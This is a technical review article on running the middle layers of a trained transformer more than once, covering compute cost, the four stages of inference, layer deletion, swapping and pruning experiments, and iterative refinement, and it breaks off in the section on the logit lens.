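# Repeating the middle layers of a trained transformer: what the stages of inference predict and where performance breaks down

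## How a transformer's layers can be run more than once

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. A trained model normally runs each layer once, in order.

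The arithmetic doesn't require that schedule. A program can run a stretch of layers twice before moving on, while the model stays frozen, meaning that its trained weights don't change. This is attractive because it adds computation for each token without training or storing a larger model. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how David Noel Ng, working at home on two gaming graphics cards in mid-2024, reran seven layers of an 80-layer model in this way and took first place on a public leaderboard. Two research groups have since tested the idea more systematically, in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026).

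### The residual stream and the layer

The model keeps one vector for each token, which starts as the token's embedding (an entry in a learned table). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

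A layer has two halves. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Elhage and colleagues call each half a layer and the pair a residual block, but a model described as having 80 layers usually has 80 pairs.

Most current language models use the pre-norm design, which Chen and colleagues write as

L(x) = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + MLP(LN₂(x + Attn(LN₁(x)))).

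Here x is the residual stream and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The layer normalises a copy of x, runs attention on the copy and adds the output to x. It then normalises a copy of that sum, runs the MLP on it and adds the output to the sum. The layer doesn't rescale the stream itself, so the stream can grow as more layers add to it. Gemma 2, one of the two families that Lys and colleagues tested, also normalises after attention and after the MLP, which may make it better suited to running layers repeatedly.

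A layer's output L(x) is its input x plus an update F(x), so L(x) = x + F(x). For a text of T tokens and a model of width d, every layer's input and output are tables of T by d numbers. Any layer's output is therefore the right size to be any other layer's input, so layer 6 can follow layer 4, layer 60 or itself.

Matching shapes guarantee that the program runs, but the output of one layer could still be useless to the layer that receives it. In training, layer 10 always received the output of layer 9, and gradient descent fitted layer 10's weights to the statistics of that output. Ng points out that no layer ever received the output of a later one during training, which is what happens when a program jumps back to an earlier layer.

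### Deleting, swapping and repeating

Experiments on frozen models change the running order by deleting, swapping or repeating layers. Deleting a layer leaves out its update, so the stream goes directly from the layer before it to the layer after it. Swapping exchanges two neighbouring layers. With layers numbered from 1, deleting layer 3 gives the order 1-2-4-5, and swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried both changes at every depth of several models. From these experiments, they proposed that depth divides into four stages of inference.

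In this report, repeating a layer means running it again without removing any layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a different operation, in which copies of the centre layer replace a whole block of consecutive middle layers. This removes the block's other layers as well as adding passes through the centre one, so a bad result could come from either change.

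The window is the contiguous run of layers that a program repeats. The pass count K is the number of times the window runs, so K = 1 is the unmodified model and K = 2 means one extra pass. A window of more than one layer can be repeated in two orders. Whole-window repetition runs the whole sequence of layers K times. Layer-by-layer repetition runs the first layer K times, then the second layer K times, and so on.

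Ng's example uses a nine-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 8 and layers 2 to 6 as the window. The table lists this example alongside the other changes to the same model.

| Change | Running order | Layer runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8 | 9 |
| Delete layer 4 | 0-1-2-3-5-6-7-8 | 8 |
| Swap layers 4 and 5 | 0-1-2-3-5-4-6-7-8 | 9 |
| Replace layers 2 to 6 with copies of layer 4 | 0-1-4-4-4-4-4-7-8 | 9 |
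| Repeat layers 2 to 6, whole window, K = 2 | 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-2-3-4-5-6-7-8 | 14 |
| Repeat layers 2 to 6, layer by layer, K = 2 | 0-1-2-2-3-3-4-4-5-5-6-6-7-8 | 14 |

Whole-window repetition creates one connection that didn't exist in training, from the output of layer 6 to the input of layer 2. All other connections are between layers that were adjacent in training, although from the new connection onward, layers receive different vectors from the ones they normally would. Layer-by-layer repetition creates five new connections, each from a layer's output to its own input, but never sends the stream from a late layer back to an early one.

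In both orders the second pass differs from simply doubling the first update. If g stands for the whole window and F(x) = g(x) − x for the window's update, two passes give

g(g(x)) = x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)).

When the layers run a second time, the model computes their update from a residual stream that already contains the first update. The second update may be smaller than the first, be just as large, or point in a different direction. Naive looping feeds the layers' output straight back into them, while damped looping adds only part of each extra update.

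A model with N layers has N(N + 1)/2 possible windows for each value of K, which is 45 for the nine-layer example and 3,240 for an 80-layer model. When an experiment reports the best of several thousand windows, that window will look good partly by luck.

### What an extra pass costs

Running m of a model's N layers one more time means N + m layer runs per token instead of N. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) therefore gives the compute per token as (N + m)/N times the original. For K passes through those m layers, the factor is (N + m(K − 1))/N. The nine-layer example uses 14/9, or about 1.56, times the original compute. Ng's 80-layer model, a version of Qwen2-72B with layers 45 to 51 run twice, uses 87/80 times the original, which is just under 9 percent more. Four passes through the same seven layers would use 101/80 times the original, or 26 percent more.

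The formula treats all layers as needing equal compute and leaves out the embedding and the final output step, but it agrees well with measured speed. Sukthanker and Cameron studied loops that, by this formula, take 1.25 to 1.29 times the compute of the original model. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor, each token took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long to generate with those loops, and throughput fell by about a fifth.

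Repeating layers does not change the number of distinct weights. Ng's published model grew from 72 to 78 billion parameters only because the file stored the seven repeated layers twice. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng's follow-up post, explains that a program can instead use the same stored weights for both passes. The extra pass then takes computing time and some additional cache, but no more memory for parameters.

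When a model generates text, attention in every layer compares the new token with all the earlier ones, using two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. The key-value cache stores these vectors so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token.

A layer that runs twice produces two sets of keys and values for the same token. In Sukthanker and Cameron's loops, each extra pass stores its own set, which requires a larger cache. Chen and colleagues keep only one set. Standard software appends every new entry, so an uncorrected loop would leave K entries for a single position, and later tokens would attend to tokens that do not exist. To prevent this, their program discards the entries after each pass, then runs the window once more to write a single set. This last run is in addition to the K passes, so the formula understates the computation in their scheme by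 one run of the window. When they left the window's layers with no entry, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 58.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so a careless implementation could easily make repetition look worse than it is.

### How the experiments measure a change

Some measures compare the modified model with the original. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much their probability distributions for the next token differ. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the modified model gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the distributions are identical. Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad and colleagues call it relative accuracy.

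Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the modified model gives 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Top-1 agreement is unaffected because both models rank "Paris" first.

Perplexity compares the model's predictions with real text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss at each position is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.3 nats is a perplexity of about 27, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 27 equally likely tokens. In the example, perplexity at that position rises from 1.11 to 1.67 if the text continues with "Paris" and falls from 10 to 2.5 if it continues with "Lyon", while the KL divergence is 0.23 in both cases.

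KL divergence and top-1 agreement can show that a change did little damage but not that it helped, because a corrected mistake counts as a departure from the original just as a new mistake does. Showing a benefit requires measuring perplexity or accuracy on tasks with known answers. However, Sukthanker and Cameron found that many loops lowered perplexity only by flattening the output distribution, which helps an overconfident model even when its predictions are otherwise no better. They corrected for this by rescaling each candidate's confidence to its best value before comparing perplexities.

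Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. In Lys and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for the option's length. Raw accuracy can mislead when guessing already scores well, so Sun and colleagues rescaled their Llama 2 results to put random guessing at 0 and the full model at 1.

The standard error of an accuracy score, √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n questions, estimates how much the score would typically change with a different sample of the same number of questions. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, Lys and colleagues report 68.75 ± 1.30 percent for an unmodified Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which matches the formula for about 1,270 questions. Their best looped version scored 69.53 ± 1.29 percent. The gain of 0.78 points is smaller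 than either standard error, so on its own it is weak evidence of an improvement.

Dismissing every gain of that size would be too strict, though. Both versions of the model answer the same questions and agree on most of them, so much of the sampling error is common to both and cancels in the difference. A paired test, which compares the models question by question, is therefore better, and Sukthanker and Cameron use one throughout. Small tests remain a problem whatever the method. The standard error on 16 right-or-wrong questions can be 12.5 points. Ng searched for windows with 16 mathematics questions and 16 questions about emotions, scored with partial credit. For the second post, Ng remeasured the leading candidates on 120 and 139 questions, reasoning that a lucky draw of 16 could shift the rankings.

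### Tolerance and benefit

Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate the deletion or swapping of most middle layers surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the same layers to be safe to repeat, because if a layer is redundant enough to remove, running it twice should do little harm. Sun and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. Their models also tolerated skipped and reordered middle layers, but replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was the most damaging change they tried, clearly worse than skipping those layers.

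A toy case with a single number in place of the residual stream shows why the inference does not always hold. Suppose one layer adds F(x) = (10 − x)/2 to x, which moves x halfway towards 10, and another always adds 5. Starting from 0, both produce 5. Deleting either one leaves 0, so a deletion experiment gives the same result for both. A second pass gives 7.5 for the first layer and 10 for the second. With further passes, the first layer's output approaches 10, while the second's grows without limit. Even for the first layer, 7.5 is not necessarily better than 5, because the later layers received 5 throughout training.

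A model that tolerates deleting a layer can work without that layer's update, and one that tolerates swapping two layers depends little on the order of their updates. Repeating a layer is different because it computes the update again from a stream that already contains it. Whether the second pass is harmful, harmless or useful depends on what the middle layers do to the stream.

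## The four stages of inference and the experiments behind them

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. With these stages, they tried to explain why deleting or swapping layers did severe damage at the start of the model, sometimes severe damage at the end, and little in between.

The first version of their paper, from June 2024, covered 11 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, four Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and three Phi models from Microsoft. A revision in June 2025 added Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and a small test of repetition. The original abstract described the four stages as "universal". The abstract of the version for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, drops that word and renames the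 fourth stage residual calibration.

### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer of a model in turn, and separately swapped each layer with the next, running a million tokens of text through the model each time. The text came from the Pile, a public dataset that EleutherAI used to train Pythia and that includes text like GPT-2's training data, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the errors. They measured KL divergence and top-1 agreement only for the GPT-2 and Pythia models. For the other model families, the only evidence on deletion and swapping is benchmark scores.

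The altered models retained 72 to 95 percent of the original model's top-1 predictions. Even 95 percent agreement allows a lot of divergence in longer outputs. If disagreements were independent, such a model would match the original for twenty tokens in a row only 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

The first layer is an exception. Deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions in every model. The entropy of the output, −Σ P(t) ln P(t), rose very high, which means the model spread its probability over a great many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers was about as destructive in Pythia models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

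In the middle of the model, swapping two layers hurt performance less than deleting one. This makes sense, since a swap keeps both layers' updates in the residual stream and changes only the input each layer uses to compute its update. Lad and colleagues took the result as evidence that some of the operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, though they wanted further experiments before relying on that.

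GPT-2 also withstood layer deletion better than Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and probably encourages redundancy. GPT-2 layers are also smaller. The largest GPT-2 model divides 1.5 billion parameters among 48 layers, whereas the Pythia model of nearly the same size has 24, so deleting one Pythia layer removes about twice as many parameters. Lad and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of dropout, layer size and other design differences.

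Why does so little break? Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write out the sum that makes up the final residual stream,

x_N = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + F_N(x_{N−1}),

where x₀ is the embedding and x_i is the stream after layer i. Besides removing F_j, deleting layer j changes the input to every later layer. If F_j is small compared with the stream, both effects should be small. Deleting an early layer should do more damage, because more layers remain to receive the altered input.

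Lad and colleagues favour a related account from research on image-recognition networks, in which residual connections let training build many shallow subnetworks. The outputs of these many subnetworks are added together, so losing one rarely changes the result. However, the contributions aren't independent. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open models they examined.

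How well a model tolerates losing layers depends on the size and redundancy of their updates, and we can't use it to identify what the layers compute. Lad and colleagues used other measurements for that.

| Stage | Approximate position | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join word pieces into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage from deletion |
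| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build representations of meaning in context | Rising probe accuracy, with little movement towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint to the last few layers | Turn those representations into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons; intermediate predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features no longer needed and adjust confidence | Suppression neurons; large MLP outputs |

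### Detokenization

A tokenizer often splits one word into several tokens, and a name nearly always takes more than one. If early layers put these pieces back together, their attention should concentrate on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the share of attention going to the previous five tokens and found that it was higher in the early layers than in later ones. Attention output was also largest relative to MLP output in the first few layers.

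They then looked for individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) that join the tokens of a word. They tested the heads on 16-token sequences, some of which ended in a four-token word. One head in layer 2 of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, with the most attention on the first. This pattern was absent when the last four tokens didn't form a word. Earlier research had named such heads "subjoiner heads".

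Lad and colleagues regard the first layer more as an extension of the embedding than as an ordinary layer. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP has access only to the current token. Without the first layer, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) have since tested this stage more directly in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another to find the components responsible for an effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they traced the joining of English word pieces to a two-step process in layer 1. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers involved varied. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding,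 which rotates attention's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position.

GPT-2 belongs to the second type, in which detokenization continues well beyond the first layer. Yet deleting a layer from GPT-2 is catastrophic only at the very first one, which makes deletion damage a questionable marker of the stage. Detokenization itself appears to be real, since Busigin and Pinter could tell from early activations alone whether it had succeeded, with a score of 0.94 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The depth at which it finishes has to be measured for each model.

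### Feature engineering

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues rely heavily on other researchers' results. Linear probes for places and dates improve steadily through the first half of a model. Model-editing research locates factual recall in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. Altering a model's internal representation of sentiment or truth has the greatest effect at similar depths.

Their own probe, in the 2025 revision, used the word-in-context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" might mean the side of a river in one and a financial institution in the other. The best accuracy was about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This weakly supports the idea that the middle layers work out the meaning of words in context, although a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly.

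Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, applying each model's output matrix to the residual stream after every layer and comparing the resulting prediction with the final one. The KL divergence between the two predictions fell very little over the first half of the model. They concluded that these layers produce features without yet using them to make a prediction.

The output matrix can only reveal a prediction that the residual stream already expresses in the form the last layer uses. If a model had largely determined the next token by layer 10 but held that information in another form, the logit lens would give the same flat curve. The experiment therefore locates the depth at which the prediction becomes readable, around the midpoint in these models, which may be later than the depth at which the model forms it.

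Lad and colleagues also found a change near the midpoint when they swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) to compare the outputs with those of the unmodified model. In the first half of the model, an MLP moved one place earlier produced an output similar to the usual output of the MLP it replaced. This similarity dropped sharply around the midpoint. In the second half, an MLP's output stayed close to its own usual output and was nearly perpendicular to its neighbours'.

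Adjacent MLPs therefore seem to have overlapping functions in the second stage and more specialised ones in the third. In the second half of the network, the outputs of neighbouring attention layers became perpendicular in Pythia but more alike in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 can refine its output more gradually because it has more layers, but with two models this is only a guess.

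### Prediction ensembling

The MLP in each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying w by the output matrix W gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of each token in the vocabulary. For some neurons, nearly all of these effects are close to zero and a few are large and positive. Lad and colleagues, following earlier work on GPT-2, call these prediction neurons. Suppression neurons have a few large negative effects instead. This classification uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of text.

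In all 11 models of the 2024 version, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint. Their number peaked at roughly 85 percent of the depth and then declined. The logit-lens prediction started moving quickly towards the final output at about the depth where prediction neurons became common. The Phi models had unusually many prediction neurons, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer, but Phi-1 had fewer than the other Phi models and also approached its final prediction more slowly. These are correlations across depth and between a few models. Lad and colleagues didn't remove the prediction neurons to test whether the prediction would still move quickly towards the final output without them.

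"Ensembling" is the idea that many prediction and suppression neurons each contribute a little evidence about the next token. The test case used passages in GPT-2 XL, each with 24 tokens of context, where the next token either was or wasn't the ending "-ing". Linear probes were trained to tell the two cases apart from the activity of one neuron or several together, drawn from 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons. Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than probes on any single neuron, and probes on some groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model itself.

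The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained to choose between two options while the model has to choose from the whole vocabulary. Several neurons would also be expected to carry more information than one. The experiment shows that evidence for "-ing" is spread over many neurons, as ensembling requires, but it doesn't show that those neurons act independently or that the same holds for whole layers.

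### Residual sharpening

Prediction neurons become less common near 90 percent of the depth, yet the intermediate prediction keeps moving towards the final one, in some Pythia models faster than before. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons are responsible, since these are densest in the last few layers and outnumber prediction neurons there. The MLP outputs are also largest there in all 11 models. A late layer could use suppression neurons and large MLP outputs to cancel features that earlier layers needed but that would now distort the output, or to lower the scores of unsuitable tokens.

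"Sharpening" suggests that the distribution becomes more concentrated, and in many models the entropy of the logit-lens prediction does fall with depth. In some Pythia models it rises again in the last layers. Suppression neurons can concentrate the distribution by lowering the scores of tokens ranked just below the top one, or flatten it by lowering the top token's score. The NeurIPS version uses the word "calibration", which covers both effects. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) also describes a separate phase in the upper layers that corrects the model's confidence.

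The sensitivity of the last layer fits this stage well in Pythia but less well in GPT-2, where swapping the last two layers did little harm. GPT-2 is also unusual in that attention's contribution relative to the MLPs jumps in the final layer, while in the other families it keeps falling with depth. Lad and colleagues speculate that this is because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both the embedding and the output, which forces the two ends of the model to represent tokens in the same way.

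### How far the evidence goes

Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, with several stages sometimes under way in the same layer. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token, such as the answer to a factual question, may be processed differently. The first and last stages have the clearest experimental support, which comes from experiments that damage the model and from studies of specific components. For feature engineering and prediction ensembling, the two stages that matter most for repeating middle layers, the evidence is more correlational.

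In the 2025 revision, Lad and colleagues tested repetition directly by running each layer in a window of three or five layers twice in a row (K = 2), as in 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8. Repeats in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, as one would expect if those layers push the residual stream towards a prediction and a second run pushes it further. Lower entropy means the model is more confident, but it doesn't show whether the favoured token is right. The only benchmark improvement they show is for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, which is weak evidence of a general benefit.

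### Reordering many layers at once

Sun and colleagues altered long runs of middle layers, a larger change than deleting one layer. They left the same number of layers untouched at each end and changed all the layers between. The experiments mainly used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer Google model that encodes text instead of generating it. Sun and colleagues call the idea layers as painters and compare the residual stream to a canvas that passes along a line of painters, each of whom adds a few strokes or none.

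The first experiment tested whether different layers use the same representation. Averaged over the benchmarks, the residual stream after one middle layer had a high cosine similarity to the stream after any other middle layer, even a distant one. The first few layers and the last one or two differed from the rest. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the groups were roughly the first layer, the next three, a long middle and the final one or two. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters divided similarly, but their final group was exactly one layer at every size.

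High similarity could come partly from the residual stream, because each layer's output contains everything that came before it. Sun and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the similar layers were also the ones they could skip or swap.

Their three groups match the four stages at the beginning and end of the network but not in the middle. The long middle group includes both feature engineering and prediction ensembling, with no visible break at the midpoint, where prediction neurons appear. Both findings can be true, since a change in what the layers add may be small compared with what the residual stream already contains. A shared representation across the middle layers is therefore not evidence that those layers do the same job.

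Sun and colleagues compared several ways of running the middle layers:

- skipping them altogether
- running them in reverse order
- running them in a random order, averaged over ten shuffles
- running them in parallel, so that each receives the same input, and averaging the outputs

Performance fell gradually as more layers were affected in all four cases. Random order did the least damage, followed by reverse order, parallel running, and skipping. Evidently a layer can still contribute usefully when its input doesn't come from the layer that normally precedes it. Random order probably beats reverse order because a shuffle keeps half of all pairs of layers in the right order on average, while a reversal keeps none.

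The poor showing of parallel running may be partly an artefact. If M layers each produce x + F_i(x), the average of their outputs is

x + (1/M)(F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_M(x)).

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers divides each layer's update by M, so with ten layers the residual stream receives a tenth of their combined update. This could also explain why sending the averaged output through the same layers several more times recovered some of the lost performance, and why the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to M.

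The general pattern held for Mistral 7B, which has a similar design to Llama 2. Performance dropped more for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, especially when layers were reordered, which matches its greater fragility in the single-layer experiments. The standard evaluation for BERT includes some training after the layers are changed, so those results overstate how well a frozen model would perform. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT with its own weights frozen, training only a new output layer.

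The damage depended heavily on the task. Scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell most steeply under most of the changes, and GSM8K was the one benchmark that didn't degrade gradually when layers ran in parallel. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell less. In one GSM8K problem, about the price of three sets of clothes, the model with parallel layers set up every calculation correctly but got the multiplication wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. Sun and colleagues infer that mathematics requires steps in a fixed order within a single pass through the layers, and that common-sense questions depend less on such steps.

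The tests also differ in how the model answers. A GSM8K answer takes dozens of generated tokens, and one wrong digit makes it incorrect, while a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few options. The difference in scores might therefore come from small errors accumulating and have nothing to do with arithmetic. Research on layer pruning has partly settled this question.

### What pruning removes

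Pruning deletes layers permanently to make a model smaller and faster. Gromov and colleagues circulated their results early enough for Lad and colleagues to cite them in 2024 as a sign of redundancy. To choose which n layers to remove, they computed the angular distance between the stream entering a run of n layers and the stream leaving it,

d(x, y) = (1/π) arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ),

and cut the run with the smallest distance. They then "healed" most of the pruned models with a little fine-tuning, so their main results aren't about frozen models.

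On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 percent of the layers for the Llama 2 family, about 35 percent for Mistral 7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the first Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly. The safest layers to remove were mostly deep ones, past the middle of the model but not including the last layer.

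Loss on ordinary text, however, rose with every layer removed, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag began to fall at once. To test whether the length of the answer was responsible, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, so long answers alone don't explain the damage. They concluded that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and much less for stored knowledge. But they class HellaSwag as a reasoning task that pruning readily harms, while Sun and colleagues class it as a common-sense task that holds up better, so "reasoning" may be too loose a label for what pruning damages.

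In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3, without fine-tuning. Removing some layers made almost no difference. Removing certain others sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, but barely affected the quality of news summaries. The critical layers were in different places in different models.

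They then tested arithmetic separately from the writing of long answers. The model had to answer prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" with one digit. On 200 such problems, removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 substantially reduced accuracy. Because each answer was a single digit, errors accumulating across generated tokens can't explain the drops. The layers whose removal reduced accuracy here were largely the same ones whose removal reduced it on GSM8K. When writing code, Qwen 2.5 produced many more unbalanced parentheses without layer 23.

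Fine-tuning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy on the one-digit problems across three model families from 72.5 to 29 percent, and fine-tuning on answers written by the original models raised it to 51.1 percent. A pruned Llama 3.1 model scored 0.9 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning on solutions to the same kind of problem and 51.5 percent after. The intact model scored 79.3 percent. Shrestha and colleagues don't rule out full recovery, since their main experiments used a single graphics processor and modest amounts of data.

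These results limit what we can conclude from the 72 to 95 percent figure. Lad and colleagues averaged it across a million tokens of general text, very few of which are answers to sums. A middle layer can therefore look dispensable by that measure even if the model needs it for arithmetic.

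## Evidence for and against iterative refinement in the middle layers

Iterative refinement is the hypothesis that successive layers make small improvements to one shared representation. If the middle layers work this way, running them again might improve the representation further. But researchers have used the phrase for three different claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

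| Claim | Meaning | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Each layer moves the prediction closer to the model's final output | Read a prediction after every layer |
| Shared space | Layers read and write information in the same form | Skip or reorder layers, or use one layer's probe on another |
| Shared operation | Layers compute roughly the same update from the same input | Put one layer in another's place |

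Convergence and a shared space don't imply a shared operation, as a toy case with a single number in place of the residual stream shows. If three layers always add 5, 3 and 2, a stream that starts at 0 goes to 5, 8 and 10. Each layer acts on the same number and brings it closer to the final value, but running the middle layer twice would raise that final value to 13. If all three layers instead apply the earlier rule of moving x halfway towards 10, they produce 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and repeating any of them brings the result closer to 10, at 9.375.

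Iterative refinement directly supports repeating the middle layers only if those layers perform the same operation, because running one again then does what an additional layer would have done. Even then, the updates must get smaller as the residual stream approaches its target.

### Origins in image-recognition networks

The idea comes from residual networks (ResNets), image classifiers built from units that, like transformer layers, add their output to their input. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single units from a trained ResNet with 54 of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, barely changed unless the unit was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, an older design without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Swapping more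 random pairs of ResNet units raised the error only gradually.

Veit and colleagues' explanation was that data can go either through a unit or around it, so n units create 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one unit removes half of the paths, and deleting ten of the 54 still leaves 2⁴⁴ paths. They concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble of many shallow networks, and Lad and colleagues favour the same account for transformers. This account gives no reason to expect a unit to do anything useful when it is run a second time.

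In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out that the ensemble account does not explain how a unit can work when its input keeps changing. They proposed that all the units in a stage (a run of units with the same image resolution) estimate the same features. If a_k is the value of a feature after unit k and A is the value it is converging to, the average of a_k − A over many images should be zero. In a 50-layer ResNet tested on 5,000 images, this average was close to zero in three of the four stages. The spread of a_k − A also shrank from unit to unit, which Greff and colleagues took as a sign of refinement.

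The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody knows the true value of A, so the spread was presumably measured against the stage's own final output, and any sum approaches its own total as fewer terms remain. In a random walk of N steps, for example, the typical distance to the end point after k steps is proportional to √(N − k), so it shrinks at every step even though the steps are random. The same caution applies whenever researchers measure how quickly a model approaches its own final output, as they later did with language models.

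Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, used the loss instead. Let loss(x) be the loss the network would have if it classified the image directly from x. For small updates,

loss(x_N) ≈ loss(x₀) + F₁(x₀)·g₀ + F₂(x₁)·g₁ + … + F_N(x_{N−1})·g_{N−1},

where g_i is the gradient of the loss at x_i, the direction in which it rises fastest. A negative product means that the unit's update lowers the loss. Training therefore favours updates that point against the gradient, and each unit resembles a step of gradient descent on the representation instead of on the weights.

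The cosine similarity between each unit's update and the gradient was negative throughout four ResNet designs, and most negative in the later units. In two of the designs, however, the first few units changed the representation by up to twice its own size, and deleting them severely damaged performance. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early units build new representations and later ones refine them.

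They also tested repetition by running the last unit of a trained 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times (K = 21). Repeating the unit unchanged made the activations explode. When they scaled its output down, the loss improved on the training images but got worse on the test images. Accuracy rose from 43 to 53 percent on borderline test images, where a 10 percent change in probability would flip the answer. There were only about 51 of these images, so the gain was roughly five more correct answers in a test set of 10,000.

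In another experiment, most of the units in each stage shared one set of weights from the start of training. This worked badly until each pass had its own normalisation settings. With these settings, the test error was 6.6 percent, compared with 7.0 for an ordinary network of the same size and 6.1 for an unshared network with three times as many parameters. A single operation trained for repeated use can evidently replace much of what the later units do, but this doesn't mean that separately trained units have all learned the same operation.

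### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens amounts to setting the updates of all the remaining layers to zero. In GPT-2, the first model researchers tried it on, the resulting predictions approached the final one fairly steadily. This result did a lot to popularize iterative refinement as a description of language models.

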